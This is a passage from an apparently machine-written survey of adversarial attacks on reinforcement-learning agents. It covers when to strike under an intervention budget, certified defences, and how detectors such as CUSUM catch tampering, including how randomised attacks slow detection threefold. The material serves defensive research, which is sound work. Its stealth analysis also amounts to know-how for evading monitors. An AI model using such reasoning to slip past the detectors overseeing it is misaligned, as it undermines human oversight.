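The search also grows quickly with the number of steps. Trying 200 angles at one step takes 200 simulations, but trying every pair of angles over two steps would take 40,000. The attacker has to finish the search before the agent acts.

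### Why confidence misleads on a straight road

Sun and colleagues ran the preference-gap rule on the same tasks. The rule requires an agent that chooses from a list of separate actions, so for TORCS they used A3C to train another driver that chose among a small set of steering positions. With the rule, they had to attack about 80 of the 400 steps in a run to do as much damage as one well-chosen intervention.

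Many of those attacks occurred while the car was on a straight road. In the run that Sun and colleagues examined, the preference gap was high from step 65 to step 95, while the car was going straight. Their own measure peaked between steps 105 and 135, when the car was near a corner and less stable.

The reward in TORCS grows with speed along the road and shrinks as the car drifts from the centre. A car collects the most reward on a straight, where it can go fast and stay centred. Sun and colleagues think this is why the agent prefers one action so strongly there. But if the car steers wrongly for one step, it loses only a little reward and the run continues, because it can correct the error at the next step.

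A more general reason is probably that an algorithm like A3C keeps making the better action more likely, even when it is only slightly better. After enough training, the agent can be almost certain about a choice that hardly matters. Suppose that on a straight, steering correctly leads to a total reward of 100 and steering wrongly for one step leads to 99. In a corner, the totals are 60 and 5, because the wrong step makes the car crash. A well-trained agent might give the correct action a probability of 0.95 in both places, and then the preference gap wouldn't distinguish them. Kos and Song's rule, which attacks when the expected reward is high, would choose the straight, where an attack does less harm.

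Karino, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2020), in *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return*, avoid this problem by measuring the variance of the Q-values across actions. A high variance marks a state where the choice of action makes a dramatic difference to success or failure. In the invented example, the variance is 0.25 on the straight and about 756 in the corner. Karino and colleagues wanted to speed up training and make agents easier to understand, not to attack them. Their results suggest that much of what an agent needs to learn concerns a few especially critical states, which is some evidence that this concentration comes from the tasks and isn't peculiar to attacks. The measure depends on the accuracy of the agent's own Q-value estimates.

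In Pong and Breakout, the preference gap and the lookahead picked out similar moments, probably because the agent's preference for one action in these games is strongest when a mistake is hardest to undo.

### An attacker that learns when to strike

The critical point attack works only if someone can define danger for the given task. Sun and colleagues tried using predicted rewards instead of such a definition, but the predictions became inaccurate over longer stretches. Their second method, the antagonist attack, doesn't need a definition of danger.

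The antagonist is another reinforcement-learning agent. At each step it receives the same state as the victim and outputs a number between 0 and 1 and a wrong action for the victim to take. If the number is above 0.5, the attacker alters the victim's observation to cause that action. The antagonist's reward is the negative of the victim's, so it learns by trial and error which interventions reduce the victim's reward most.

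A counter tracks the antagonist's interventions in each run. Once the count reaches $N$, the antagonist can't intervene again until the next run. This is a true intervention budget, unlike the thresholds in the earlier attacks. In the critical point attack, $N$ is only the length of one strike, and nothing in the procedure prevents a second strike if the victim survives the first. The counter also applies during training, so the antagonist learns under the limit it will face later.

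A weakness of the design is that the antagonist's input doesn't include the counter. The same state always leads to the same decision, so the antagonist can't become more selective when it has one intervention left. Sun and colleagues partly make up for this by training a separate antagonist for each budget from one to five.

They tested it on the two Atari games and on four tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, where the victim balances a pole on a cart or makes a simple body run or hop. The table shows how many interventions they reported each method needed to reduce the victim's reward significantly.

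| Task | Lookahead | Antagonist | Preference-gap rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORCS (driving) | 1 | Not tested | About 80 |
| Pong | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Breakout | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Hopper (one leg) | Not tested | 1 | Not applicable |
| Inverted Pendulum | Not tested | 2 | Not applicable |
| Walker2d (two legs) | Not tested | 3 | Not applicable |
| HalfCheetah | Not tested | 5 | Not applicable |

The preference-gap rule doesn't apply in MuJoCo because the victim chooses forces on a continuous scale, so there is no list of actions to compare.

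### Two interventions per point, not per game

The Atari step counts seem to cover a single lost ball rather than a whole game. Sun and colleagues say that the antagonist needs three steps "in one life cycle", and that the lookahead needs two to stop the paddle from catching the ball. Their percentages fit this reading. In Pong, the six interventions of the preference-gap rule made up 9.0% of the steps, which implies a stretch of about 67 steps. A whole game in Kos and Song's experiments lasted about 1,250 frames, or about 60 for each of the 21 points needed to win.

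Making the agent lose all 21 points would then take 42 interventions with the lookahead, 63 with the antagonist and 126 with the preference-gap rule, which is close to the 120 that Kos and Song used. An attacker limited to two interventions in a whole game of Pong could take one point from the agent, and the agent would probably still win.

The size of the improvement over earlier work also depends on the comparison. In Sun and colleagues' own tests, the preference-gap rule needed only 9.0% of the steps in Pong and 4.5% in Breakout, and lookahead reduced the number of interventions from six to two in Pong and from five to two in Breakout. Their introduction instead compares 25% of the steps for the preference-gap rule with one or two steps for the critical point attack, and Ilahi, Usama and colleagues (2020) report the same figures in their survey, *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial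 Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*. From those figures, a reader could easily conclude that lookahead cut the number of interventions in Pong from hundreds to two.

The 25% figure is an average over the five games Lin and colleagues tested, which did not include Breakout or TORCS. Of the three direct comparisons, only the driving one shows a large difference.

### What the low counts depend on

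All these attacks work best where a single mistake can't be undone. A car that hits a wall can't continue, and a one-legged robot that starts to fall has little chance of recovering. HalfCheetah needed the most interventions of the four MuJoCo tasks, and it is the one where the standard simulator doesn't end the run when the body tips over. Four tasks are too few to prove the connection, but Pong and Breakout also fit it, because each mistake loses the agent only one point or one life and the attacker has to start again with the next ball.

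Intervention counts from different tasks can't be compared directly, because steps can differ in length. A step in MuJoCo lasts about 4 milliseconds, so five interventions last only about 20 milliseconds in total. If the designers had divided time more finely, the same push would have taken more steps.

Sun and colleagues also assume that the attacker can make the victim take any action at the chosen step. They rely on the Carlini and Wagner method, which they say misleads a network on every individual input. The procedure they describe makes the network rank one action from a list highest, but they don't explain how to force an exact steering angle on a driver that outputs a continuous number. They also report no limit on how much the attacker changes the input. If the attacker could only push the victim away from its preferred action, a single step might no longer be enough.

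An intervention budget covers only the final run, not the training that both methods need beforehand. Sun and colleagues trained the prediction models on about 20 million frames, collected while the victim was training. For the Atari games, the models predicted the contents of the console's memory, because the researchers couldn't easily get the position of the ball from the screen. The MuJoCo antagonists trained for 8 million frames by repeatedly attacking the victim. An attacker who can copy the victim and its environment needs little more than computing time for this training, but neither method would work as described against a victim that the attacker can meet only once.

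### How much random timing achieves

Neither paper compares its chosen steps with an equal number of random ones, which is the most direct way to test whether harm is concentrated. *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (2023) makes this comparison for Pong. The researchers trained a network on recordings of runs to find the states that best predict whether the agent wins, then disturbed the agent's action in the 30 states the network ranked highest. Each recorded run was 200 steps long, so 30 states are 15% of a run.

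Disturbing 30 random states lowered the agent's win rate by 55 percentage points. Choosing the states with a network trained on recordings of that agent lowered it by 78 points, and adding recordings of other agents increased the drop to 86. Choosing when to attack helped, but at this rate random timing achieved well over half of the effect.

When the researchers trained the network on one agent and attacked others that differed in random seed, amount of training or network design, the win rate fell by only 31 to 40 points. Attacking at random times lowered it by 50 to 63 points. This suggests that an attacker can't learn the critical moments of Pong from just any competent player. Training the network on several agents produced drops of 77 to 85 points against unfamiliar ones, so the attacker needs a varied set of agents to practise on.

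Later work on learned timing suggests that a few steps are rarely enough for a whole game. In *Learning key steps to attack deep reinforcement learning agents*, Yu, Chen and Lin (2023) made a Pong agent lose every point by attacking 3.9% of the steps, while random attacks at the same rate barely hurt it. That is close to the rate of two interventions in 67 steps, which is about 3%. In Space Invaders, Seaquest and Riverraid, they attacked 10 to 18% of the steps. Their perturbations only pushed the agent away from its preferred action, which may explain part of the difference, but Pong is also unusually easy to attack in only a few steps.

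## Spending a fixed budget over a run (2020–2025)

Most of the timing rules described so far score each step by itself, but an attacker with a strict budget also has to consider whether a better opportunity will come later.

### The value of an unused intervention

Suppose the attacker has $k$ interventions left at step $t$, with the victim in state $s$. Let $h_t(s)$ be the total reward the victim would lose, now and later, if the attacker intervened at this step and never again. Let $V_t(s,k)$ be the largest loss the attacker can expect to cause from step $t$ to the end of the run. Then

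$$V_t(s,k)=\max\Big\{\mathbb{E}\big[V_{t+1}(s',k)\big],\;\; h_t(s)+\mathbb{E}\big[V_{t+1}(s'',k-1)\big]\Big\},$$

where $s'$ is the next state if the attacker does nothing and $s''$ is the next state after an intervention. When no interventions or no steps are left, $V$ is zero. The attacker should intervene when

$$h_t(s) \;>\; \mathbb{E}\big[V_{t+1}(s',k)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[V_{t+1}(s'',k-1)\big].$$

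The right-hand side is the value of keeping the intervention for later. The attacker can calculate it with dynamic programming, working backwards from the last step.

Take a run of three steps and an attacker with one intervention. At each step, the harm available is a random number drawn evenly between 0 and 1, and the attacker sees it before deciding. At step 3 there is nothing left to wait for, so the attacker should accept any harm at all, which is 0.5 on average. At step 2 they should therefore attack only if the harm is above 0.5. That happens half the time and yields 0.75 on average. Otherwise they wait and expect 0.5, so reaching step 2 with the intervention unused is worth

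$$0.5\times0.75+0.5\times0.5=0.625.$$

At step 1 the threshold is then 0.625, and the whole plan is worth

$$0.375\times0.8125+0.625\times0.625\approx0.695.$$

Attacking at a random step would do 0.5 on average, and an attacker who could see all three numbers in advance would do 0.75.

A fixed threshold, like the one in the preference-gap rule, does worse. The best one in this example, about 0.455, gives an expected harm of 0.659. In about 9% of runs, no step qualifies, so the attacker never uses the intervention.

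The thresholds also depend on how many interventions are left:

| Interventions left | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Two | 0.375 | 0 | 0 |

An attacker with two interventions can be less selective at step 1 than an attacker with only one. In a longer run, the attacker has to be more selective. With one intervention and 20 steps, the threshold at step 1 is about 0.92.

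The example leaves out most of what makes real attacks difficult, because it assumes that the attacker knows how harm is distributed and that an intervention doesn't change later opportunities. The general formula allows for such changes by distinguishing $s'$ from $s''$, and it also counts harm that appears only later. *ARB4WM*, for instance, tests agents that carry an internal state from one step to the next, so an altered frame can corrupt that state as well as the current action.

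*Optimal Cost Constrained Adversarial Attacks For Multiple Agent Systems* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) solves a small version of the problem exactly. Two attackers falsify the locations that two victims observe for themselves on a circle of three locations, over five steps. The attackers' state includes each attacker's remaining budget. The best plan reduced the victims' reward to about 51% of normal, while random attacks reduced it to roughly 84%.

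This is a weak test of saving because the two attackers together had enough budget to attack both victims at every step. Each started with 10 units, and each attack was listed at 1 to 3 units. The optimal plan probably won by using better false locations. Lu and colleagues also study a budget that refills at every step, so the attacker has no reason to save and only decides how to divide each step's allowance between the victims.

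For larger problems, the attacker can learn the plan by trial and error. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows that attacking a victim with a fixed policy is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, which standard algorithms can solve efficiently if the victim's environment has few enough states to list. In the paper's model, the attacker's allowed actions depend only on the current step. To handle a limit on the whole run, the attacker can add the number of remaining interventions to the state, which multiplies the number of states by at most $B+1$. This increase is manageable when $B$ is three, but an Atari game already has too many states to list.

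An attacker can also plan only a short way ahead. Lee and colleagues' second attacker has a budget for the total size of its changes to the victim's actions. It simulates the next several steps and works out the most harmful change at each. It then scales the whole sequence down to fit the budget, makes only the first change, subtracts that change from the budget, and plans again from the resulting state. With the same budget, this attacker did significantly more damage than one that considered each step separately. Replanning matters because the simulation drifts from what the victim actually does.

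### Putting a price on each attack

Yu and colleagues replaced the budget with a fixed penalty $\lambda$ for each intervention. Their attacker receives the negative of the victim's reward and loses $\lambda$ each time it intervenes. A DQN agent learns when an attack is worth the penalty, so the method doesn't require a definition of danger or the assumption that confidence is a sign of importance.

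Every budget tight enough to matter provably has a matching price that leads to the same best attack. But the proof treats the budget as a limit on the average number of interventions across runs, which is looser than a cap on each run. In the three-step example, a price of 2/3 leads to an average of one intervention per run and an expected harm of 0.83, more than the 0.75 that an attacker capped at one intervention per run could achieve with perfect foresight. The attacker does this by intervening two or three times in 26% of runs and not at all in 30%.

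The penalty per attacked step that matches a given budget is also hard to find. In Pong, with a short training period, the attacker never intervened at a penalty of 1, attacked 5.3% of the steps at 0.1 and attacked 15.8% at 0.001. Yu and colleagues suggest starting near the reward the attacker could destroy divided by the number of steps, but they acknowledge that someone with a strict budget may struggle to find the right value.

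A small constructed game shows why hand-made rules can fail. The victim makes three choices in a row, and the attacker may change two of them. At the first choice, left and right look equally good to the victim, which goes left. Every ending on the left is worth between −1 and 1, while one ending on the right is worth −10. The attacker should use the first intervention to send the victim right and the second to push it into the −10 ending. Rules based on confidence or high expected reward skip the first choice, because the victim has no preference there and expects more reward later. They attack the second and third choices instead, which lowers the victim's reward only to −1.

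The first intervention in the best plan does no harm by itself. Its value comes entirely from what it allows the second one to do, which the formula counts in the $V_{t+1}(s'',k-1)$ term. A rule that scores each attack only by its own damage can't find such a plan.

Yu and colleagues also compared their learned attacker with the preference-gap rule, Kos and Song's rule and random timing, using the same attack rate and perturbation method for all four. This comparison was missing in 2017. The table shows the victim's average score, so lower numbers mean a more harmful attack.

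| Game | Steps attacked | No attack | Random | High value (Kos and Song) | Preference gap (Lin and colleagues) | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 3.9% | 18.4 | 15.4 | 15.7 | −11.4 | −21.0 |
| Space Invaders | 10.3% | 1,063 | 1,292 | 1,018 | 398 | 104 |
| Seaquest | 13.5% | 1,280 | 978 | 662 | 746 | 362 |
| Riverraid | 17.9% | 11,057 | 8,981 | 7,014 | 3,495 | 446 |

The preference-gap rule beat random timing in all four games, so it finds steps that matter, even though the victims were DQN agents and the rule had to convert their Q-values into probabilities. Kos and Song's rule did little better than random timing in Pong and Space Invaders. Each score averages only ten runs, and some vary widely, which is probably why the Space Invaders agent appears to play better under randomly timed attacks than under no attack.

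The learned attacker gained its advantage after training for 200 million frames, as many as the victim. With a twentieth of that training, it did no better than the simple rules in several games, and in Riverraid it did worse when attacking less than 20% of the steps. Yu and colleagues conclude that simple rules are competitive when the budget is small. This suggests that attackers limited to a few interventions don't need much sophistication. The result may also reflect the training method, because an attacker that rarely intervenes gets little practice at intervening.

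### A driving attacker that keeps count

A penalty on interventions still lets the attacker exceed the budget in any one run. *Less is More* (Fan, Lei and colleagues, 2024) sets a strict cap instead. The victims are simulated cars turning left across traffic at a junction without lights, in runs of at most 30 steps. At each step, the attacker observes what the car observes, the acceleration or braking the car is about to choose, and the number of interventions remaining. The attacker then decides whether to intervene and which action to induce. It can learn to become more selective as the budget runs down, unlike the antagonist of Sun and colleagues, which did not see its own count of interventions.

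The attacker earns 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. Fan and colleagues chose this over the negative of the car's reward because the car earns reward for speed, so an attacker could score well just by slowing it down.

They tested four driving agents in 100 runs each. They made the perturbations in two ways, and the table gives results for one of them, PGD, a repeated version of FGSM.

| Driving agent | Collisions, no attack | Collisions, timed attack | Average interventions | Collisions, constant attack | Average interventions |
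|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10% | 96% | 2.7 | 95% | 18.4 |
| SAC | 0% | 98% | 3.4 | 79% | 22.8 |
| TD3 | 20% | 90% | 2.1 | 99% | 17.8 |
| FNI-RL | 2% | 89% | 3.0 | 97% | 17.1 |

FNI-RL was designed for safe driving, but it was only slightly harder to crash. The timed attack caused collisions in 88 to 96% of runs when it used ordinary FGSM. Random attacks caused fewer collisions despite altering more than 20 steps per run, but they also chose their false actions at random, so timing alone doesn't explain the difference.

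Fan and colleagues then trained attackers against FNI-RL with caps from five to ten interventions. All the attackers used far fewer than allowed, averaging 2.6 with a cap of five and 3.0 with a cap of ten. Collision rates still rose from 86% to 94%.

One reason for the unused interventions is that a crash ends the run. Another may be the training procedure. Fan and colleagues stop a training run as soon as the budget reaches zero, in order to balance the data the attacker learns from. If the last intervention causes a collision two steps later, the attacker never gets credit for it. This probably teaches the attacker to keep an intervention in reserve. (Evo-Attacker, the attack on teams of language-model agents, can also hold back.)

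Spare interventions let the attacker try again when a perturbation doesn't produce the intended action. The attacker with a cap of ten averaged three interventions, with a standard deviation of 2.3, so some runs took many more. When Fan and colleagues lowered the cap at test time, three or four attacked steps were enough for a collision rate above 70% in most cases, compared with around 90% under the full cap. A defender who assumed the budget was three, the average number used, would underestimate this attacker.

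Fan and colleagues describe three or four steps as about 10% of a run, but that is a share of the 30-step maximum, and runs that end in a crash are shorter. The constant attacker intervenes at every step, so its average of 17 to 23 interventions is also the average length of its runs. If runs under the timed attack were about as long, three interventions would be 13 to 18% of the steps.

The attack's success also depends on the amount of traffic. With fewer cars on the road, the timed attack caused collisions in 64 to 84% of runs. Even an attacker who could set the car's acceleration directly caused them in only 70 to 84%, because there was often nothing to hit, so better perturbations would not have helped much.

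Fan and colleagues also score each attack's efficiency by multiplying its collision rate by $e^{-0.05n}$, where $n$ is the number of interventions. This equals the chance of causing a crash unnoticed if each intervention had an independent 4.9% chance of being discovered. On average, the timed attack scored more than twice as high as the constant one. But they chose the 0.05 themselves and did not run a detector. With 0.01 instead, the timed attack's advantage against the PPO driver would fall from about 107% to 14% when both attacks use FGSM.

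### When fewer attacks do more harm

In the SAC row of the driving table, the attacker that intervened three times caused more crashes than the one that intervened at every step. *Strategically-Timed State-Observation Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Qiaoben, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar result for victims with continuous actions. The attack uses a fixed method of altering frames and a separately trained strategy that decides only which frames to alter. It did more damage than attacking every frame.

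In theory, a larger budget can never hurt an attacker who plans well, because they can leave the extra interventions unused. A constant attacker can't skip any steps, even if a perturbation would misfire and push the victim towards a better action or rescue it from a mistake that an earlier one caused. These results therefore reflect the quality of the perturbations as much as their timing. The effect was inconsistent in the driving tests, where the constant attack with FGSM crashed the SAC car slightly more often than the timed one (94% against 88%).

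Radio jamming is a clearer case because the attacker changed only the timing rule. In *Adversarial Jamming Attacks and Defense Strategies via Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2020), a victim picks one of 16 channels in each time slot and tries to find one in good condition. The attacker tries to guess and jam that channel. A neural network gives the attacker a probability for each channel, and the attacker jams the most likely one only if its probability is above a threshold.

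When Wang and colleagues lowered the threshold to make the attacker use more of its budget, the attacker jammed more often, but the victim's accuracy went up. They suggest that the additional jams were unnecessary and made the attack more predictable. The victim kept learning while under attack, so it could still learn something about the attacker from a jam that failed to block it.

### Pacing an attack

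Wang and colleagues limit the attacker to a share $\theta$ of the slots in each period of 1,000. If $\theta$ is 0.3, the attacker may jam 300 times, then has to wait for the next period. To avoid running out early, the attacker resets the threshold at the end of each period, using the network's probabilities from that period to estimate which level would select the right share of slots.

The estimate is never exact. If the network becomes more confident, too many slots qualify and the attacker runs out of jams before the period ends. If it becomes less confident, part of the budget goes unused. Both happened in the simulations, so the actual attack rate was usually a little below $\theta$. Unused jams don't carry over, and a bad estimate affects at most one period, so it does less harm to the attack than it would under a single allowance for the whole run.

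With a jamming rate of 0.3, the victim found a good channel 34.6% of the time, compared with more than 85% without an attack. Wang and colleagues saw little benefit in jamming more often, but their own results were stronger without a budget, when the victim's accuracy was 20% or lower about four-fifths of the time.

Pacing matters more when the budget doesn't refill. *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Singh, 2023) studies an attacker who changes an agent's rewards during training to teach it a policy the attacker has chosen. The attacker has a hard limit on the total size of the changes over all of training. In one task, MountainCar, the agent must get an underpowered car up a hill, choosing from a short list of actions. Every change in this task is the same size, so the limit also caps the number of changes.

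A greedy attacker adds a bonus to the reward whenever the agent takes the action the attacker wants and a penalty whenever it doesn't, so every training step uses some of the budget. An adaptive attacker only penalises other actions, so it uses less of the budget as the agent learns what the attacker wants.

Suppose training lasts 240,000 steps, as it did for MountainCar, and the budget covers 48,000 changes. The greedy attacker runs out after a fifth of the training. The adaptive attacker also makes a change at nearly every step early in training if the agent starts out taking mostly wrong actions. But if the agent is wrong only 20% of the time over all of training, the same budget lasts to the end.

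If the greedy attacker runs out of budget early, the agent goes on learning from true rewards, which contradict what the attacker taught it, and corrects itself. With equal budgets, the adaptive attacker always did better. It did fairly well even when its budget ran out slightly too soon, because by then the agent rarely tried anything except the actions the attacker wanted and so was slow to discover that the penalties had stopped.

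The adaptive attacker saves changes by making none when the agent already behaves as it wants, without estimating what a change would be worth later. This works because the harm is a lasting habit that the attacker has to build up over thousands of steps. An attacker targeting a driving agent needs only one crash, so it has no reason to spread three interventions evenly over the run.

### A guarantee for any timing

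A defence against one timing rule might not stop the next. McMahan and colleagues model the search for the best defence as a game in which the victim commits to a policy and the attacker then responds as harmfully as possible. If the attacker can alter observations, finding even an approximately optimal defence is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. The problem is tractable in many cases when the attacker cannot alter observations, but most of the attacks described here do.

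Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, aim to guarantee a minimum level of performance whatever the attacker does within a limit. Their agent adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each observation before acting on it. If the attacker's changes are small compared with the noise, an attacked run is hard to tell apart from an unattacked run with unlucky noise, so the agent's results can't change much.

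The limit applies to the total size of all the changes $\delta_t$ in a run:

$$\sqrt{\sum_t \lVert\delta_t\rVert^2}\;\le\;C.$$

(Kumar and colleagues call this limit $B$, but it doesn't count interventions.) Suppose the noisy agent reaches some target reward with probability at least $p$ when nobody attacks it. The theorem states that under any attack within the limit, it still reaches the target with probability at least

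$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-C/\sigma\big),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. If $p=0.9$ and the total size of the changes equals one standard deviation of the noise, then $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)\approx1.28$, and the floor is $\Phi(0.28)\approx0.61$. An agent that wins 90% of its games will win at least 61% of them under attack. If the attacker's limit is twice as large, the floor drops to 24%.

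The attacker may decide when to use the budget based on everything that has happened in the run so far. Allowing this was the hard part of the proof, because earlier guarantees for image classifiers assumed that the attacker chose one change without seeing the noise. Kumar and colleagues show that no attack can do more damage than one that uses the whole budget on a single number in the first observation. They also construct an artificial task in which an attack reaches the floor exactly, so improving the formula would require further assumptions about the task.

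Earlier methods certified at each step that no attack could change the agent's action. If certification failed at a single step, the guarantee for the whole run was lost. Policy smoothing allows some actions to change as long as the total reward stays high enough, which suits games like Pong, where many actions don't matter.

To test a defense that guarantees agents a minimum score, Kumar and colleagues built an attack that saves its budget. At each step, the attacker looks for a perturbation that would make the agent take the action with the lowest Q-value, and applies it only if that Q-value is below the highest one by more than a preset threshold. In Pong and a pole-balancing task, undefended agents under this attack scored below the defended agents' guaranteed minimum. Defended agents scored well above that minimum under attack, though Kumar and colleagues couldn't tell whether the guarantee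 is conservative or their attack on those agents was weak.

The Pong result covers a single point, which takes about 100 steps. Kumar and colleagues found that the guarantees do not scale to a full game, and the formula suggests this is because the attacker's changes add up across points. An attacker who may make changes of total size $\sigma$ during each point could reach $\sqrt{21}\,\sigma\approx4.6\sigma$ over 21 points. An agent with a 90% chance of reaching its target would then be guaranteed only about a 0.05% chance.

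The theorem also gives a guarantee against an intervention budget if each change has a size limit. If the attacker makes at most $B$ changes, each of size at most $c$, their total size is at most $c\sqrt{B}$. With $c=\sigma/2$, an agent that normally wins 90% of its games wins at least 61% against any four changes and at least 24% against any sixteen, wherever the attacker places them. Raising the noise $\sigma$ protects against more changes but makes the game harder to play, which lowers $p$.

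A guarantee against small changes doesn't help an agent that reads text, because an attacker can replace a whole search result. A guarantee for such an agent has to limit the number of altered items. In the simplest scheme, the agent asks several sources each question and accepts the majority answer. Against a budget of three alterations, seven sources are enough if all the unaltered ones agree, since the attacker can corrupt only three of the seven answers even by using all three alterations on one question. The agent has to run seven searches instead of one, and the guarantee holds only if the attacker really can't make a fourth alteration.

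## Whether fewer changes are harder to detect (2021–2026)

Researchers usually assume that the risk of detection limits how many changes an attacker makes. Few of the attacks described so far were tested against a detector, so it helps to spell out what this assumption requires.

### The assumption as a formula

Suppose a detector catches each change with probability $p$, independently of the others, and catching one ends the attack. Suppose also that each change has a 0.4 chance of achieving what the attacker wants. If the attacker makes $k$ changes, the chance that at least one works and the detector catches none is

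$$(1-0.6^k)(1-p)^k.$$

The first factor grows with every change and the second shrinks.

| Changes | $p=0.02$ | $p=0.1$ | $p=0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| 6 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 0.12 | Below 0.01 |

The attacker does best with six changes if the detector has a $p=0.02$ chance of catching each one, three if $p=0.1$, and two if $p=0.3$. The best number rises slowly as the detector gets worse, reaching only twelve at $p=0.001$.

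This illustration uses invented numbers. It shows that a budget of two or three is sensible under some assumptions, several of which fail in practice.

The formula assumes that the attacker fixes $k$ in advance and makes all $k$ changes, even if the first one works. An attacker who can see that the attack has worked will stop. If getting caught is no worse for them than failing, they have no reason to set a limit and can keep trying until they succeed or get caught. With $p=0.1$, they would succeed 78% of the time, compared with 57% for the best fixed number of changes. Someone attacking a driving agent is in roughly this position, because a crash ends the run.

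The assumption that detections are independent is also doubtful, because a detector that misses one change will probably miss a similar one. Suppose that half the time the detector can't recognise the attacker's method at all, and otherwise it catches each change with probability 0.2. The average is still 0.1 per change, but an attacker who makes twenty changes now goes undetected 51% of the time, compared with 12% if detections were independent.

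The value of $p$ depends heavily on the kind of change. *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (2022) reports detectors that in most cases missed fewer than 4% of altered observations. With $p=0.96$, the attacker does best by making only one change, which succeeds undetected just 1.6% of the time. In tests by He and colleagues on 1,000 altered game states from each of several attacks, two detectors caught far fewer of the states altered by their own attack, or by another that generates its changes with a neural network, than of those altered by other attacks. An attacker facing a good detector would gain more by finding a kind of change the detector misses than by making fewer changes.

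Both tests score observations one at a time, so they don't measure how suspicion builds up over a run. Like the formula above, He and colleagues' detection rate counts only altered states, so it leaves out false alarms.

### Two changes of the same size

In *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel*, Russo and Proutiere treat detection as a statistical problem. Their attacker changes the victim's actions before they reach the environment. The victim sees what happens next but not which action the environment received.

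Researchers often try to keep such attacks hidden by limiting the size of each change. Russo and Proutiere argue that this does not guarantee that an attack will go undetected. A size limit helps if the victim can compare the altered signal with the original, but often the victim can only judge from the consequences, which depend on how the environment works.

In one example, a shop can hold up to 35 items, and customers buy six a day on average. Each day an agent decides how many items to order, and an attacker alters the order. Suppose the agent orders enough to bring the stock to 20. If the attacker adds three items and customers buy fewer than three, more than 20 are left at the end of the day. That can't happen without tampering, so the agent can be certain of an attack. With this demand, it would happen after about 6% of such changes. If the attacker instead removes three items, the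 result looks to the agent like a busy day. Both changes are the same size, but only adding items can give the agent proof of tampering.

Russo and Proutiere also derive an upper limit on the harm an attacker can do, which depends on the environment but not on the victim's policy. They take this as a hint that retraining the victim may not always help and that detection may be the better defence, though a loose upper limit is weak evidence for this. More practically, they give a method for computing the least detectable attack that does a given amount of damage. A defender could use it to compare policies before choosing one.

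### Log-likelihood ratios and KL divergence

A detector that knows how the environment behaves with and without an attack can measure the evidence in each observation $x$. It uses the log-likelihood ratio

$$z(x)=\ln\frac{P_1(x)}{P_0(x)},$$

where $P_1(x)$ is the probability of the observation under attack and $P_0(x)$ its probability otherwise. A positive value points towards an attack and a negative value away from one.

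Suppose the attacker always removes three items from the shop's order, and one day nine items seem to have gone. Without an attack, customers bought nine, which has a probability of 6.9%. With an attack, they bought six, which has a probability of 16.1%. The second probability is 2.33 times the first, and the logarithm of that ratio is 0.85. If only six items seem to have gone, the logarithm is −0.59, because that observation is more likely without an attack.

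The KL divergence is the average of $z$ when the attack is really happening:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_1,P_0)=\sum_x P_1(x)\ln\frac{P_1(x)}{P_0(x)}.$$

It is zero if the attack changes nothing the victim can see, and infinite if the attack can produce something impossible, such as more than 20 items in the shop. It is about 0.69 per day for an attacker who removes three items, assuming the shop never runs out of stock, but only about 0.086 for an attacker who removes one.

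### CUSUM and the time to detection

A single busy day proves little, so the detector has to add up the evidence. The cumulative sum detector, or CUSUM, keeps a running score

$$c_t=\max(0,\;c_{t-1}+z_t)$$

and raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. If nine, ten and then eight items seem to have gone on three successive days, the score climbs from 0 to 0.85, 2.05 and 2.49. A quiet day with four items gone brings it back to 0.30. The score can't fall below zero, because otherwise months of normal operation would build up a large negative total that an attacker would first have to use up.

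A low threshold gives quick alarms but more false ones. Let $T$ be the average number of steps between false alarms (here it is not the length of a run), and let $I$ be the average evidence per step once the attack has started. When $T$ is large, the shortest average delay that any detector can guarantee, whenever the attack begins, is about

$$\frac{\ln T}{I}$$

steps, and CUSUM comes close to it. If the defender accepts one false alarm every 10,000 steps, an attack with $I=0.1$ takes about 92 steps to detect and one with $I=0.01$ about 921. Making false alarms a hundred times rarer only lengthens the first delay from 92 to 138 steps, because $T$ enters through its logarithm. The attacker can therefore gain much more by reducing the evidence in each step than the defender loses by demanding fewer false alarms.

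In the shop, these formulas give a delay of 13 days if the attacker removes three items from every order, and 107 days if the attacker removes one.

### The same damage, three times as long to detect

Russo and Proutiere compared simulated attacks on the shop. One attacker could change each order by at most three items, with no limit on KL divergence. Another could choose its changes at random, but its average KL divergence per step was capped at 0.21. The researchers tuned the attacks to reduce the shop's reward by similar amounts and averaged the results over 100 simulations. CUSUM took roughly three times as long to detect the attacker with the KL cap.

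This is good evidence that size is a poor measure of stealth, though it comes from one small problem. The comparison was fair to the size-limited attacker because the researchers had already removed changes that could expose it with certainty.

They also tested an attacker that followed a fixed rule and was penalised for producing evidence. When the penalty was low, the evidence averaged about 0.56 per step in the long run. When the penalty was high, it dropped to zero. The attacker could not settle on an amount in between, because a fixed rule always makes the same change in the same situation. An attacker that chooses at random can make the change only some of the time, so the victim sees a mixture of normal and altered outcomes that more closely resembles normal behaviour.

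For a class of linear systems with normally distributed noise, Russo and Proutiere prove that the best random attack of a standard form beats the best fixed one when the attacker weighs damage against the evidence the attack leaves. The random attack makes the same changes on average but adds noise that partly blends in with the system's own. If the attacker gives damage too much weight, the system becomes unstable and the attack is no longer stealthy.

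### Many small changes or a few large ones

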